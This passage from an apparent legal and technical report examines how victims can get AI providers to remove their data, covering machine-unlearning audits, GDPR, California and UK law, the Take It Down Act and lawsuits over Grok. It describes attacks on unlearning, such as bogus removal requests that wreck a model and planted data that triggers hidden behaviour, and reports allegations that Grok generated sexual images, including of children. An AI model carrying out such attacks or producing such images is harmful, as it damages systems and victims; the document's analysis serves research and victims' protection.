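Outsiders could also use the gap to work out whose data the provider had removed. To hide the gap, the software has the old model draft every answer. If the score suggests that a draft contains removed data, the software rejects it and requests another without the same words. The old model therefore stays in use behind a filter, with whatever it memorised, and the patients get something closer to output blocking than to removal.

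The researchers added this to eleven existing methods. In the news part of MUSE, the average score for telling removed texts from kept ones rose from 0.846 to 0.993, where 1 is perfect. The score for knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell from 0.569 to 0.380, partly because the removed and kept articles overlapped so much. On TOFU, the method generally improved that score. The researchers warn against using it on open-weight models, because the gap could help someone with the weights extract the removed text.

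Sarmasarkar and colleagues audit the removal method instead of a single removal. They repeatedly train a model and then apply the method, choosing at random which batches of data the model learns and then forgets and which it never sees. An auditor uses the final model to guess which batches were forgotten and which were never seen. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how far an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one, and the more often the auditor is right, the larger $\varepsilon$ must be.

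On pictures and Shakespeare's text, methods with a mathematical guarantee passed with very small values of $\varepsilon$. Methods without one, including gradient ascent, often passed only with $\varepsilon$ above 50. At 50, one probability could be about 5 sextillion times the other, so the guarantee would be worthless. A small value means that a method passed this test, but it doesn't prove that the method works.

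In *TrustErase* (2026), an outside authority trains the original model and gives secret codes to the companies that run it. The authority can then check whether a company is serving a model with the requested data removed. Of these proposals, this scheme comes closest to checking the model that users receive, but a leading AI company is unlikely to let somebody else train its models.

| Proposal | What the provider would have to do | What the clinic would still have to trust |
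|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Keep the old model and let an auditor run both models on the removed data | That customers use the model the auditor saw |
| Tiwary and colleagues | Keep the old model running and calculate the scores | The provider's own figures |
| Sarmasarkar and colleagues | Repeat training and removal many times | That the provider used the same method on the clinic's records |
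| *TrustErase* | Let an outside authority do the original training | The authority |

Zhou's and Tiwary's proposals both require the provider to keep the old model, which an attacker needs to reconstruct the removed text. With Zhou's method, the provider could lock the old model away with the other evidence and destroy it after the audit, but Tiwary's method requires keeping it for as long as the service runs.

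### Removal requests that damage the model

A victim needs a removal process that is open to people without an account. If the provider changes its model in response to requests, other people can misuse that process to damage the model.

*Unlearn and Burn* (2024) describes attackers who asked for the removal of pictures that had never been in the training data. Processing these requests cut an image classifier's accuracy to 3.6% on a task with ten categories, where guessing would score 10%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, accuracy fell to 0.4%. Most of the checks the researchers tried either missed well-disguised requests or severely interfered with genuine ones.

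Removal requests that look legitimate can also do harm. In a language model, the internal representations of unrelated things can overlap, so removing one can damage another. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this overlap to attack knowledge that their requests never mentioned. After they removed carefully chosen items from Llama 3.1 with the unlearning method NPO, its average score on questions about certain medical terms fell from 0.83 to 0.44, while its score on unrelated subjects fell only from 0.74 to 0.70. A provider that tested only the requested items would have reported success. The researchers note that such damage could also happen by accident.

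They repaired most of the damage, raising the medical score to 0.79, but the repair also brought back some of what they had removed. The score for the removed items rose from 0.46 to 0.62, compared with 0.81 before the removal. If Holm's diagnosis were among those items, restoring the model's medical knowledge might restore it too.

In experiments by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), malicious unlearning requests made models give wrong answers with convincing explanations (*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*). They note that a provider can hardly verify a request without the original training data, which is another reason to keep a sealed copy of the clinic's records until the provider has decided what to do about the model.

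The provider can still accept reports from anyone, because deleting or quarantining a stored chat doesn't alter the model. Before it changes any weights, it should find the reported text in its own training records and use that copy for unlearning, not whatever the requester sent. A request about data it never trained on would then have no effect on the model.

This wouldn't stop a criminal who put the text there himself. Li and colleagues describe earlier work in which attackers planted training data so that a later removal request would trigger hidden behaviour. A blackmailer could try this by pasting text into a chat and later posing as the victim. The provider should therefore also test the changed model on subjects nobody asked it to remove.

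*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) suggests that requesters should supply only a name or similar identifier, and that the provider should work out what information the model holds about it. Holm wouldn't have to send her records again, and an attacker would have no text to tamper with. But because the provider would be removing information by name, it might also erase information about the footballer Maria Holm.

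Even honest removal requests can damage a model if there are enough of them. If each round of removals reduced a model's general ability by 3%, 20 rounds could reduce it by up to 45%, according to *SoK*. A large provider could receive that many requests in a day, so it makes sense to change the weights only when tests show that the model can reproduce somebody's data.

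## What data-protection law lets a victim demand

A provider may choose to search its logs, seal the blackmailer's chat and test its models. Whether Maria Holm can force it to do so depends mainly on data-protection law. In Europe that means the GDPR, which gives rights to the people the data describes. The clinic isn't a person, so it has no such rights and would have to rely on other laws to get its files back.

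### Who answers for an uploaded record

Holm's rights apply against controllers. A processor, which handles data for a controller on its instructions, mostly has to help its controller answer her.

The blackmailer is plainly a controller, and the GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activity doesn't cover extortion. If the provider were only the blackmailer's processor, Holm would have to ask the blackmailer to delete her diagnosis. Processors commonly promise to forward such requests to their customers, so the blackmailer might learn from her letter to the provider that somebody had noticed.

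The answer can differ for each use the provider makes of the same text. For the chat itself, the provider can argue that it acted like a company renting out storage, because the blackmailer chose the records and the question, and the software followed the blackmailer's instructions. This argument is strongest for the API, where contracts generally describe the provider as a processor. It is weaker for consumer apps, where privacy policies generally describe the provider as the controller. The provider also decides how long to keep those chats and what else to do with them.

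The provider has a weak case for being only a processor of its safety logs. Processors must keep a customer's service secure, and the provider might argue that monitoring for abuse is part of that duty. But no customer instructs Anthropic to keep a flagged chat for two years or to train a classifier on it. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides for itself what data will be used for becomes a controller for that use. Training a general model on the chat is the clearest example, because it serves the provider's own product.

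If the blackmailer used an API key stolen from a bank, the bank's contract with the AI provider would name the bank as controller, even though the bank never chose to have the patients ranked. The bank would probably become a controller of the patient list once it kept the prompts in its own monitoring records.

A controller needs a legal basis under Article 6, and for safety logs and training it usually relies on its "legitimate interests". Health data also needs an exception under Article 9. Consent is one such exception, but the blackmailer's privacy settings can't give it on Holm's behalf. Keeping a sample of the records for a legal claim could qualify for another, but it is hard to see which exception would cover training a chatbot on a stolen diagnosis.

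Providers might rely on a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the ban on using sensitive data binds a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", and in practice only after somebody complains. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, thinks the same reasoning can sometimes cover AI developers who accidentally collect health data from the web. But in its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB (2026) still expects them to delete such data when a person's request plausibly shows that they have it. So even if a provider could use this argument for pasted text, it would probably have to act on Holm's letter.

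### How far the Russmedia judgment reaches

The most important recent ruling on data uploaded by a stranger concerns an advert that an unknown person posted in August 2018 on a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia. The advert showed a woman's photographs and phone number and falsely claimed that she was offering sexual services. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. One court awarded her €7,000, but another reversed the award because it saw Russmedia as a mere host.

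On 2 December 2025 the CJEU decided that Russmedia was a controller of the data in the advert. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), a marketplace must identify adverts containing sensitive data before it publishes them and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advert unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also try to stop other sites from copying such adverts.

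The Court relied partly on Russmedia's terms of use. The law firm Matheson's *GDPR liability of online marketplaces for user published advertisements* explains that these allowed the company to copy, modify and pass on users' content, and to remove it without giving a valid reason. Russmedia therefore wasn't publishing only on the advertiser's behalf. It also decided how adverts appeared and let people post them anonymously. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, reads these points as alternatives, so any one might be enough, though she says this is unclear.

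AI providers also use what people upload for their own purposes, so this reasoning helps Holm to argue that a provider is a controller of its logs and training sets. It helps her less with the chat itself, because the Court was dealing with publication. Russmedia had made the woman's details available to anyone on the internet, while a private chat shows the patient list only to the blackmailer. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026), a paper on the judgment's practical effects, says the ruling applies only to platforms where users can publish content themselves. LexBlog also warns against drawing broad conclusions from such unusual facts.

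A good reason not to extend the checking duty to private chats is that a provider would have to screen every prompt for sensitive details about other people. A woman asking about her mother's dementia might have to prove that her mother had agreed. The Court said the checks it required of marketplaces were not the "general monitoring" that EU law forbids, but Woods notes that it didn't explain why.

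Holm therefore probably can't complain that the provider accepted the blackmailer's prompt without checking it. A woman whose former partner made a sexual image of her with Grok and posted it on X is in a much stronger position, because X publishes what its users post. The Hamburg regulator thinks a platform responsible for such content must remove it after a report and take reasonable steps to stop recognisably identical content from reappearing. It calls this "notice and sweep". It adds that the Court based these steps on the platform's general duties and did not give victims an individual right to prevent future posts.

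The judgment also helps Holm because it means a company can't escape its GDPR duties by relying on the EU's older rules that protect hosts from liability for users' content. Woods considers it uncertain whether the same holds under the newer Digital Services Act, whose wording on this point is different, while the Hamburg regulator assumes that it does.

The Court also treated Russmedia and the advertiser as joint controllers. Joint controllers must agree who is responsible for what, as Taylor Wessing (2025) points out, and no provider will reach such an agreement with a blackmailer. The lack of an agreement needn't matter to the victim, because Article 26(3) lets her use her rights against either controller. She can therefore write only to the company.

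### What Holm can ask for

If the provider is a controller, these are the main rights Holm could use:

| Right | GDPR article | What the provider would have to do | When it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 15 | Confirm that it has her data, give her a copy, and say where it came from and who received it | A copy would harm other people's rights; national law protects an investigation |
| Erasure | 17(1)(d) | Delete data it has processed unlawfully | It needs the data for legal claims; European or national law requires it to keep the data |
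| Restriction | 18 | Store the data but stop almost every other use | None of the article's four grounds applies |
| Objection | 21 | Stop uses based on its legitimate interests | It has compelling reasons that outweigh hers, or needs the data for legal claims |
| Notice to recipients | 19 | Tell each company that received the data about the erasure or restriction | Telling them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |
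| Compensation | 82 | Pay for financial loss or distress | It proves that it was in no way responsible for the harm |

Requests are normally free. The provider must answer without undue delay and within one month, which it can extend to three months for complex or numerous requests. If Holm writes on day 45, a provider that uses the full extension could reply as late as about day 136. A provider that refuses a request must say so and give its reasons within the first month.

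Holm would naturally start with an access request, because she doesn't know what data the provider has. In 2023 the CJEU held that people can normally learn the names of the companies that received their data, not just the type of company. That could reveal a reseller or review contractor she had never heard of. She can also ask for any available information about the source, which here is the blackmailer's account. The provider may refuse to name the account holder if that would harm a police investigation or infringe the account holder's own rights, but it can still tell her that the record came from a user's upload on day 3.

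But the log may expire while the provider is considering the access request. Holm should therefore use the same letter to object to training and other uses, and to ask for restriction. Under Article 18(1)(d), the provider must restrict the data while it decides whether its reasons outweigh hers. This would keep the chat out of any training run that starts in the meantime. If she needs the record for a claim, she can ask the provider under Article 18(1)(c) to keep it past its normal deletion date.

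The provider can delay erasing the data until the evidence is safe. A lawsuit or police order justifies keeping only what the case requires, which would usually be a sealed copy. Holm could still demand that the provider delete the copies in its chat store, training sets and reviewers' files.

Regulators have found that controllers often handle erasure badly. In a coordinated European enforcement exercise in 2025, they found weak procedures and difficulties with backups and anonymisation, according to Zero Day Diary's *EDPB says right to erasure is still being undermined by weak controller* (2026).

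### When the provider says it can't identify her

Under Article 11, a controller that holds data about people it can't identify doesn't have to collect more information just to answer requests. If a provider can show that it can't tell which record is Holm's, her rights to access, erasure and restriction don't apply unless she supplies details that make identification possible.

A provider whose stored chat contains Holm's full name can't rely on this merely because its tools can search only by account. She could also supply her record number and the likely upload date, which might be enough to restore her rights.

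Data-protection rights are harder to apply to records without names. Suppose the blackmailer deleted the names from the list before pasting it, leaving only record numbers and diagnoses. The clinic can still tell who patient 30417 is, but the provider probably can't. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that regulators adopted for consultation in July, says that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. It gives the example of a hospital that sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. If the excerpts don't identify anyone by themselves, the regulators judge whether they are personal data from the institute's point of view.

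Under the same draft, a processor must instead judge whether data is personal from its controller's point of view. If the provider is the blackmailer's processor, the numbered list is therefore personal data, because the blackmailer still has the names. If the provider is an independent controller, it may be able to treat the list as anonymous, and then Holm has no rights over that copy. She could change that by sending her record number, but this would also tell the provider her diagnosis.

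The provider's own masking doesn't necessarily make a record anonymous either. Under the draft, a record isn't anonymous if anyone with access could, by means they are reasonably likely to use, distinguish one person from others and treat that person differently. A record saying that a village's only vet has HIV would probably not be anonymous, even without her name.

### Compensation, complaints and borders

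Holm doesn't have to show that her distress passed some threshold of seriousness. In 2023 the CJEU also accepted that a well-founded fear of criminals misusing personal data can count as damage. She would find it harder to prove that the provider caused her distress. She was already afraid because the blackmailer had her file, and the provider would argue that a copy in a restricted log added nothing to that fear. She would have a stronger case if the provider ignored her erasure request, trained a model on the record afterwards or lost it to a second thief. She may also have a claim against the clinic if its poor security let the blackmailer in.

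She can complain to a data-protection authority for free. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), authorities can order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if nobody has asked the controller to erase it. This could matter more to the patients than any individual right, because the clinic could report the upload to the authority, which could then order the provider to deal with all 40,000 records together.

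The GDPR might not apply if the blackmailer was outside Europe. It covers processing connected with a company's European establishment, wherever the servers are. It also covers companies outside Europe that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. If a criminal in Texas pasted a German patient's record into an American account, the provider could argue that its Irish subsidiary had no part in the processing and that it had never offered the patient a service.

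The patient's best answer is the 2014 Google Spain case, in which the CJEU applied European law to a search engine run from the United States. Google's Spanish subsidiary sold the advertising that paid for the search engine, and the Court considered the two businesses inseparable. An AI company that sells subscriptions in Europe looks similar, but the link is weaker when the account and payment are both American.

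### Are the weights personal data?

Holm's rights over the stored chat are separate from what she can demand about a model trained on it. If the model's weights contain her personal data, she can in principle ask for that data to be erased too.

The data protection commissioner of Hamburg, Germany, thinks that language models don't contain personal data. The commissioner's paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a model breaks text into fragments and learns how often they occur together. The invented name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments contains information about a person. European courts have treated identifiers such as internet addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they can identify one individual. The paper argues that the numbers in a model lack that link to a specific person.

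It also plays down extraction attacks. Under European law, data doesn't count as personal if identifying someone would take unlawful means or disproportionate effort. An attacker needs skill, time and usually the original training data to tell a real record from an invented one, which may be disproportionate effort, and breaking through a provider's safeguards may be illegal.

On this view, nobody can use GDPR rights against the model itself, and unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful for another organisation to use the model. But according to the paper, people can still demand access, correction and erasure for a service's inputs and outputs, and training must respect their rights. So even under the regulator's argument most favourable to providers, Holm keeps her rights over the pasted list.

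The Enron experiments support both sides, because the researchers recovered real phone numbers but needed the original emails to recognise them. The Swiss law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* takes the middle position that a model contains only the few personal details it has memorised, and that a prompt is needed to retrieve them. Whether anybody is reasonably likely to use such a prompt depends on the application.

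In December 2024 the EDPB rejected a single answer for all models. Its Opinion 28/2024 says that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- the likelihood that somebody could extract that person's data from the model
- the likelihood that ordinary queries, whether or not the user intends it, would produce that data

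A provider can't simply assert that its model is anonymous. Regulators must consider every means of identifying people that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the weights.

The words "for every person" matter for the clinic because a model might keep nothing about 39,990 patients and still memorise the ten who appear in both the list and the ranking. A provider could show that its filters removed names and phone numbers, that it deleted duplicates and that attacks on the finished model failed. Such evidence might well persuade a regulator if the list appeared once in a single training run.

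The test is stricter for models built to produce one person's data. The Opinion gives the example of a model fine-tuned on someone's voice recordings to imitate their voice, which it says can't be anonymous. A model fine-tuned on photographs of one woman to make new pictures of her is hard to distinguish from this, so she has a much better claim to have it erased than Holm has against a general chatbot.

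If regulators accept that a model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful, though they can still punish the unlawful training. If they don't accept that the model is anonymous, they can order the provider to erase part of the dataset or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or even the model. They may also consider retraining as a remedy. The order must be proportionate, so regulators weigh the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of data, and whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible. They would be unlikely to order the destruction of a leading model over one pasted list.

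Other companies may also have the model's weights. The Opinion says the rule on notifying recipients may require the developer to notify companies that use the model. Those companies should themselves consider whether the training data came from a data breach.

### Two copyright rulings and newer proposals

In November 2025, two courts reached opposite conclusions about AI model weights in copyright cases. In London, the High Court rejected the photo agency Getty Images' claim that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy. In the words of the law firm DWF's *Tech Data Insights* (2025), "the weights of an AI model are not unlawful copies". A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. It held that memorised song lyrics in the weights were copies, because simple prompts made the model reproduce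 them.

The rulings differ partly because OpenAI's models reproduced the lyrics almost word for word, while the London court found that the model before it did not store Getty's pictures. Famous lyrics appear on many websites, whereas Holm's record may have appeared in one chat, so a court would probably find less of it in the weights. Neither ruling decides her case, because both concern copying under copyright law, while data-protection law covers information that relates to an identifiable person. Both came from courts of first instance, and the London judge later allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

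Germany's federal data-protection regulator, the BfDI, asked for views in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025). In its 2026 draft on web scraping, the EDPB accepts that providers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model. It also expects them to test models against privacy attacks, filter sensitive data out of answers and update those filters when they miss something.

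The National Law Review objects to that draft's comparison with search engines. It argues that a search engine can completely remove a result for one person, while an AI provider can only filter what a model outputs. AI companies would therefore get the same leniency as search engines without being able to offer the remedy that justified it. Retraining does offer such a remedy, but few regulators would impose the cost for one person.

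The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, published in November 2025, would make filtering more acceptable in law. It would add an exception to the ban on using health and other sensitive data, covering data that remains in AI systems despite efforts to avoid it. Companies that found such data would have to remove it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, prevent the system from revealing it. Holm might then get output blocking instead of the erasure that the current text arguably requires.

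The proposal would also let controllers refuse access requests that people use for purposes other than protecting their data. A provider might use this ground to refuse a patient who is gathering evidence for a lawsuit. If the European Parliament and the member states adopt the proposal in this form, Holm would keep most of her rights over stored chats but have less power over the models.

### California

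The California Consumer Privacy Act gives the state's residents a right to delete personal information that a business "has collected from the consumer". If Holm lived in California, this right would probably not cover her record, because the company received it from the blackmailer. She could argue that the information came from her through the clinic, but that would leave the words "from the consumer" with very little meaning. Her right to know what a business holds is wider and covers information collected about her, so she might get a copy of her stolen diagnosis but be unable to have it deleted, as under Anthropic's policy for people without accounts.

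The company has 45 days to answer, or 90 if it needs longer, so the answer to a request sent on day 45 is due by day 90 or day 135. The company can refuse to delete data that it needs for security or to comply with the law. Some medical information falls outside the Act because other privacy laws cover it, and a provider might try to claim that exemption for records stolen from a clinic.

Californians can also tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information, including health information. A provider could respond that the limit applies only when a company collects the data to infer things about people, and that it never tried to infer anything about Holm. The state's Delete Act covers companies that have no direct relationship with the person, but only if they are data brokers, which collect and sell such people's information. It doesn't cover a provider that merely stores prompts.

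In 2024 California amended the Act to state that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* reports that the amendment's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had rejected the Hamburg regulator's view, calling it "fascinating that anyone would contend" that models store no private data.

California law is therefore clearer than European law about where personal data can be, but weaker on who can have it deleted. A user who pasted in her own diagnosis could argue that the company must delete it from the model as well as the chat. The amendment didn't change the words "from the consumer", so a victim whose data a criminal pasted in has no clear right to have it deleted from either.

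### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Holm would have largely the same rights there, with the same one-month deadline. British courts don't have to follow Russmedia, because the CJEU decided it after the end of 2020, but they may take it into account. Woods also points to an older case in which a Northern Ireland court suggested that hosts could use their protection from liability as a defence against data-protection claims. A British provider therefore has a better chance with that defence than one in the EU.

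British law gives providers clearer grounds for keeping safety logs. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 recognises preventing and detecting crime as a legitimate interest that a company doesn't have to weigh against the individual's interests. A separate rule allows the use of health data where necessary to prevent or detect unlawful acts, if the use also serves a substantial public interest. Both rules require the use to be necessary, so they more clearly support keeping the blackmailer's question than keeping all 40,000 diagnoses for two years. Neither rule supports training a general chatbot on the diagnoses.

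The 2025 Act also limits a company's response to an access request to what it can find through a "reasonable and proportionate" search. A provider could say that searching everyone's chats for one name goes beyond that, so Holm should give it a narrow date range and her record number.

In the UK, a company commits a crime if it erases data to avoid disclosing it to someone who has requested it and is entitled to it. The company has a defence if it would have deleted the data anyway. A provider that let its log expire on the usual day would therefore commit no offence, even if Holm's request had arrived the week before.

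## Removal rules for sexual images

People who appear in sexual images have rules written for their situation, while Maria Holm's rights over her stolen diagnosis depend on whether the provider counts as a controller and on which country's law applies. A US platform must remove a nude or sexual picture within 48 hours if the person in it asks and never agreed to its publication. If the picture shows a child, knowingly keeping it is a crime. Both rules apply even if the victim has no account. But the 48-hour rule covers only published pictures, and neither rule covers an ordinary photograph that a criminal uploads to make a sexual one.

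### What the Take It Down Act covers

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, or to threaten to do so. It also gave online platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. A separate fingerprinting service, also called Take It Down, is for people pictured as children.

An image counts as intimate if it shows an identifiable person's genitals, pubic area, anus or (for women and older girls) nipples, or shows the person in a sexual act. Deepfakes count too, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), which reprints a notice from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces the removal rules.

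This definition leaves out many of the pictures that made Grok notorious. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used it to show women and children stripped to bikinis or less, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). A woman shown in a bikini in one of these pictures can complain under X's own rules, but the Act doesn't require X to remove it.

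The Act applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for what users post, including messages, pictures and games. It also applies to services that publish or host non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. It exempts email services, internet access providers and sites that mainly show material they select themselves.

The victim must send a signed request with her contact details, a statement that she didn't consent, and enough information for the platform to find the picture. Within 48 hours, the platform must remove it and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The FTC's notice says that copies must come down too, but leaves out the Act's limit to known identical ones. A cropped version isn't identical, and a platform could argue that it doesn't "know" about copies nobody has reported. Perceptual hashing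 would catch many altered copies, but the Act doesn't require it.

Digital-rights groups objected that people could use the process to censor lawful pictures. A platform that removes a picture in good faith is not liable even if the picture turns out to be lawful, while one that refuses a valid request risks civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The objection is fair, but the imbalance helps real victims because it gives platforms little reason to dispute their requests.

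Only the FTC can enforce the deadline, and the Act doesn't let victims sue the platform themselves. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC asks victims to report a platform that hasn't acted after 48 hours. Newsroom America reported on 20 May 2026 that the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

### One picture, three copies

Suppose a man uploads a holiday photograph of his former partner, Elena Ruiz, to the standalone Grok app, asks for a nude version, and posts the result on X.

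The copy on X is the easiest to remove. Once Ruiz sends X the link, X has 48 hours to remove the picture. It must also try to find identical copies elsewhere on X. If people have reposted the picture on other sites, she has to write to each site.

The second copy is still in the man's private Grok chat. X is a forum for users' posts, but a conversation with a chatbot isn't obviously one. Ruiz's lawyer could point out that the Act's definition mentions messages, or argue that an app with a "spicy mode" hosts such pictures as part of its business. Ruiz would still have to show that somebody published this copy, and so far only the man can see it. She would also have to tell the company where to find it. If he had created a public link to the chat, her case would be much stronger.

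X and Grok belong to the same corporate group, so Ruiz could ask about both copies in one letter. If the company removed the post but kept the chat, it would probably have complied with the Act.

The third copy is the holiday photograph in the provider's logs. It shows Ruiz clothed, and nobody has published it through Grok, so the Act doesn't apply. In Europe she could still use her data-protection rights, which don't depend on nudity or publication.

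### When the picture shows a child

US law treats a sexually explicit picture of an identifiable child as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even if software made it from an innocent photograph. Knowingly possessing it is a crime. If Ruiz were 15 and the picture were sexually explicit, the copy in the private chat would be as illegal as the one on X, and nobody would need to prove that it was published.

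The exceptions are narrow. A provider can keep the material to report it to the CyberTipline and to meet its duty to preserve it as evidence for a year. Someone with fewer than three images has a defence if they promptly destroy the images or report them to the police, and show them to nobody else.

The rule applies only to a company that acts "knowingly." A company doesn't commit this crime by storing an image it has never noticed among billions of others, and federal law requires providers to report what they find but not to search for it. A letter from Ruiz's parents could make the company aware of the image if the letter contained enough detail to find it.

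| Copy | If Ruiz is an adult | If Ruiz is a child and the image is sexually explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Altered image on X | Remove within 48 hours of a valid request | Report it, take it down and keep a secure copy for a year |
| Altered image in a private chat | Probably no duty under the Act | The same, once the company knows about it |
| Holiday photograph in the logs | No duty under the Act | Not illegal to hold; the company may have to keep it for a year if it relates to a report |

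### The 7,000 images

Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, now SpaceXSI, in March 2026. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of producing, distributing and possessing CSAM that Grok had made from real photographs. It accepts that the photographs were lawful when users uploaded them and became unlawful only after Grok altered them. This concession is probably unavoidable, but it means the possession claim can't cover the originals.

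In July two more plaintiffs joined. One, Jane Doe 4, is a woman in her twenties from Wyoming. She alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single photograph taken when she was about 11, and that he traded them online.

According to the amended complaint, xAI sent one report about her to NCMEC, which runs the CyberTipline. The plaintiffs say it contained the original photograph, which was legal to hold, and none of the generated images. They also say xAI left out the stepfather's IP address, which could have led police to him, and ignored repeated requests for it. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says this delayed the investigation for weeks. The stepfather died two days after police charged him, so no criminal trial will test the account. xAI didn't respond to reporters' requests for comment.

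Even if all this is true, xAI may not have broken the reporting law by filing a thin report, because the law lets providers decide most of what a report contains. Michigan Public quotes NCMEC's complaint that many companies omit "sufficient or actionable information" because the law doesn't require it. But the one-year preservation duty also covers related files, so xAI should still have the generated images and the login records, and should have to keep them until February 2027.

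Lieff Cabraser says NCMEC found that police could not act on 90% of xAI's reports. xAI said in another case that it had made more than 73,000 reports in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests, according to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 300 reports. This ratio doesn't show how many reports police could act on, because one offender can generate many reports and investigations take time.

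The original complaint seeks damages, including a statutory minimum of $150,000 per violation, and an order to stop the alleged illegal conduct. It includes no separate request for xAI to delete anything. An order to stop possessing the sexual images would in effect require xAI to delete them, but xAI could keep the childhood photographs.

Jane Doe 5 alleges that a classmate's adult relative used Grok on a picture from her eighth-grade graduation. Police arrested and charged him, but much of the material is still online, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*.

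xAI may not hold the main copies of the first three plaintiffs' images. The amended complaint adds Stability AI as a defendant because the app on the perpetrator's phone allegedly relied on its image tools. Stability's models are open-weight, so the plaintiffs' photographs may never have reached the company.

### The claim that Grok learned from its own output

The plaintiff in a different proposed class action, filed on 26 August 2026, is a survivor whose childhood abuse images have circulated online since at least the early 2000s. She alleges that xAI trained Grok on CSAM that included images of her, that Grok then generated new images of her, and that xAI reused such output as training data.

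The public evidence for the last step is indirect. Her lawyers point to xAI's terms, which they say treat public posts on X and Grok's own answers as training data by default. The terms permit xAI to use such material, but they don't show that these images passed its filters and reached a training run. Her lawyers also allege that the known hashes of her abuse images have appeared in Grok's deepfakes, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos*. A newly generated picture would have a different exact hash, so a match would more likely mean that somebody had posted the old file, or a lightly edited copy, on X.

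In this suit, the plaintiff makes the clearest request for deletion. She asks the court to stop xAI from generating, possessing or transporting such material and to make it destroy what Grok has already created. Her lawyers also argue that deleting files doesn't remove their influence from a trained model, so even full deletion might not undo the harm they describe.

The images that one plaintiff wants xAI to destroy may also be evidence in another plaintiff's case or in a prosecution. A judge would probably have to let xAI keep sealed copies until those cases ended.

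### xAI's defence

xAI blames its users. In a statement that Silverman (2026) quotes in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, the company said that people who made this material had deliberately broken its terms and worked around its safeguards, which it had since tightened. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make CSAM, the first such case, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

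Whether xAI can rely on Section 230 could depend on who made the picture. This 1996 law generally stops US courts from treating an online company as the publisher of what its users post. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed abuse victims' negligence claims over Apple's detection tools because of this law (Swift, 2026). The Grok plaintiffs can argue that Apple only handled its users' files, whereas Grok produced new ones. This argument is strong for the generated images but doesn't help with the uploaded photographs. The federal appeals court that covers California has also allowed a claim against Twitter for failing to report known CSAM promptly, despite Section 230.

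Adults have also brought a class action. Three of its four plaintiffs posted photographs of themselves on X in early January and say that Grok publicly posted altered versions. The fourth says her father used Grok on childhood pictures of her. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, nobody shared those on X, so X would have had nothing to remove in response to a request.

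xAI asked the judge, P. Casey Pitts, to pause the case or move it to Texas, partly because X's users had accepted terms that send disputes there. The fourth plaintiff isn't said to have used X at all, so for once not having an account helps the victim. Pitts refused both requests in late September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In July he had let the plaintiffs remain anonymous, which matters to people who are suing to keep pictures of themselves out of sight.

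The rulings reported so far in that case are procedural, and the allegations remain unproven. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia filed the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Oregon accuses the companies behind Grok and X of misleading consumers about their safeguards. Minnesota has banned nudification technology, with fines of $500,000 for each violation. xAI sued to overturn the ban, but on 4 September a federal judge refused to block it, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

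### Britain and the European Union

European regulators opened several investigations early in 2026, and they differ in which copies they can reach:

| Regulator | Opened | What it is investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | 12 January | Whether X protected people from illegal content under the Online Safety Act |
| European Commission | 26 January | Whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks under the Digital Services Act |
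| ICO, the UK data-protection regulator | 3 February | How X and xAI used personal data in connection with Grok |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | 17 February | Whether X complied with the GDPR when Grok made sexualised images of people |

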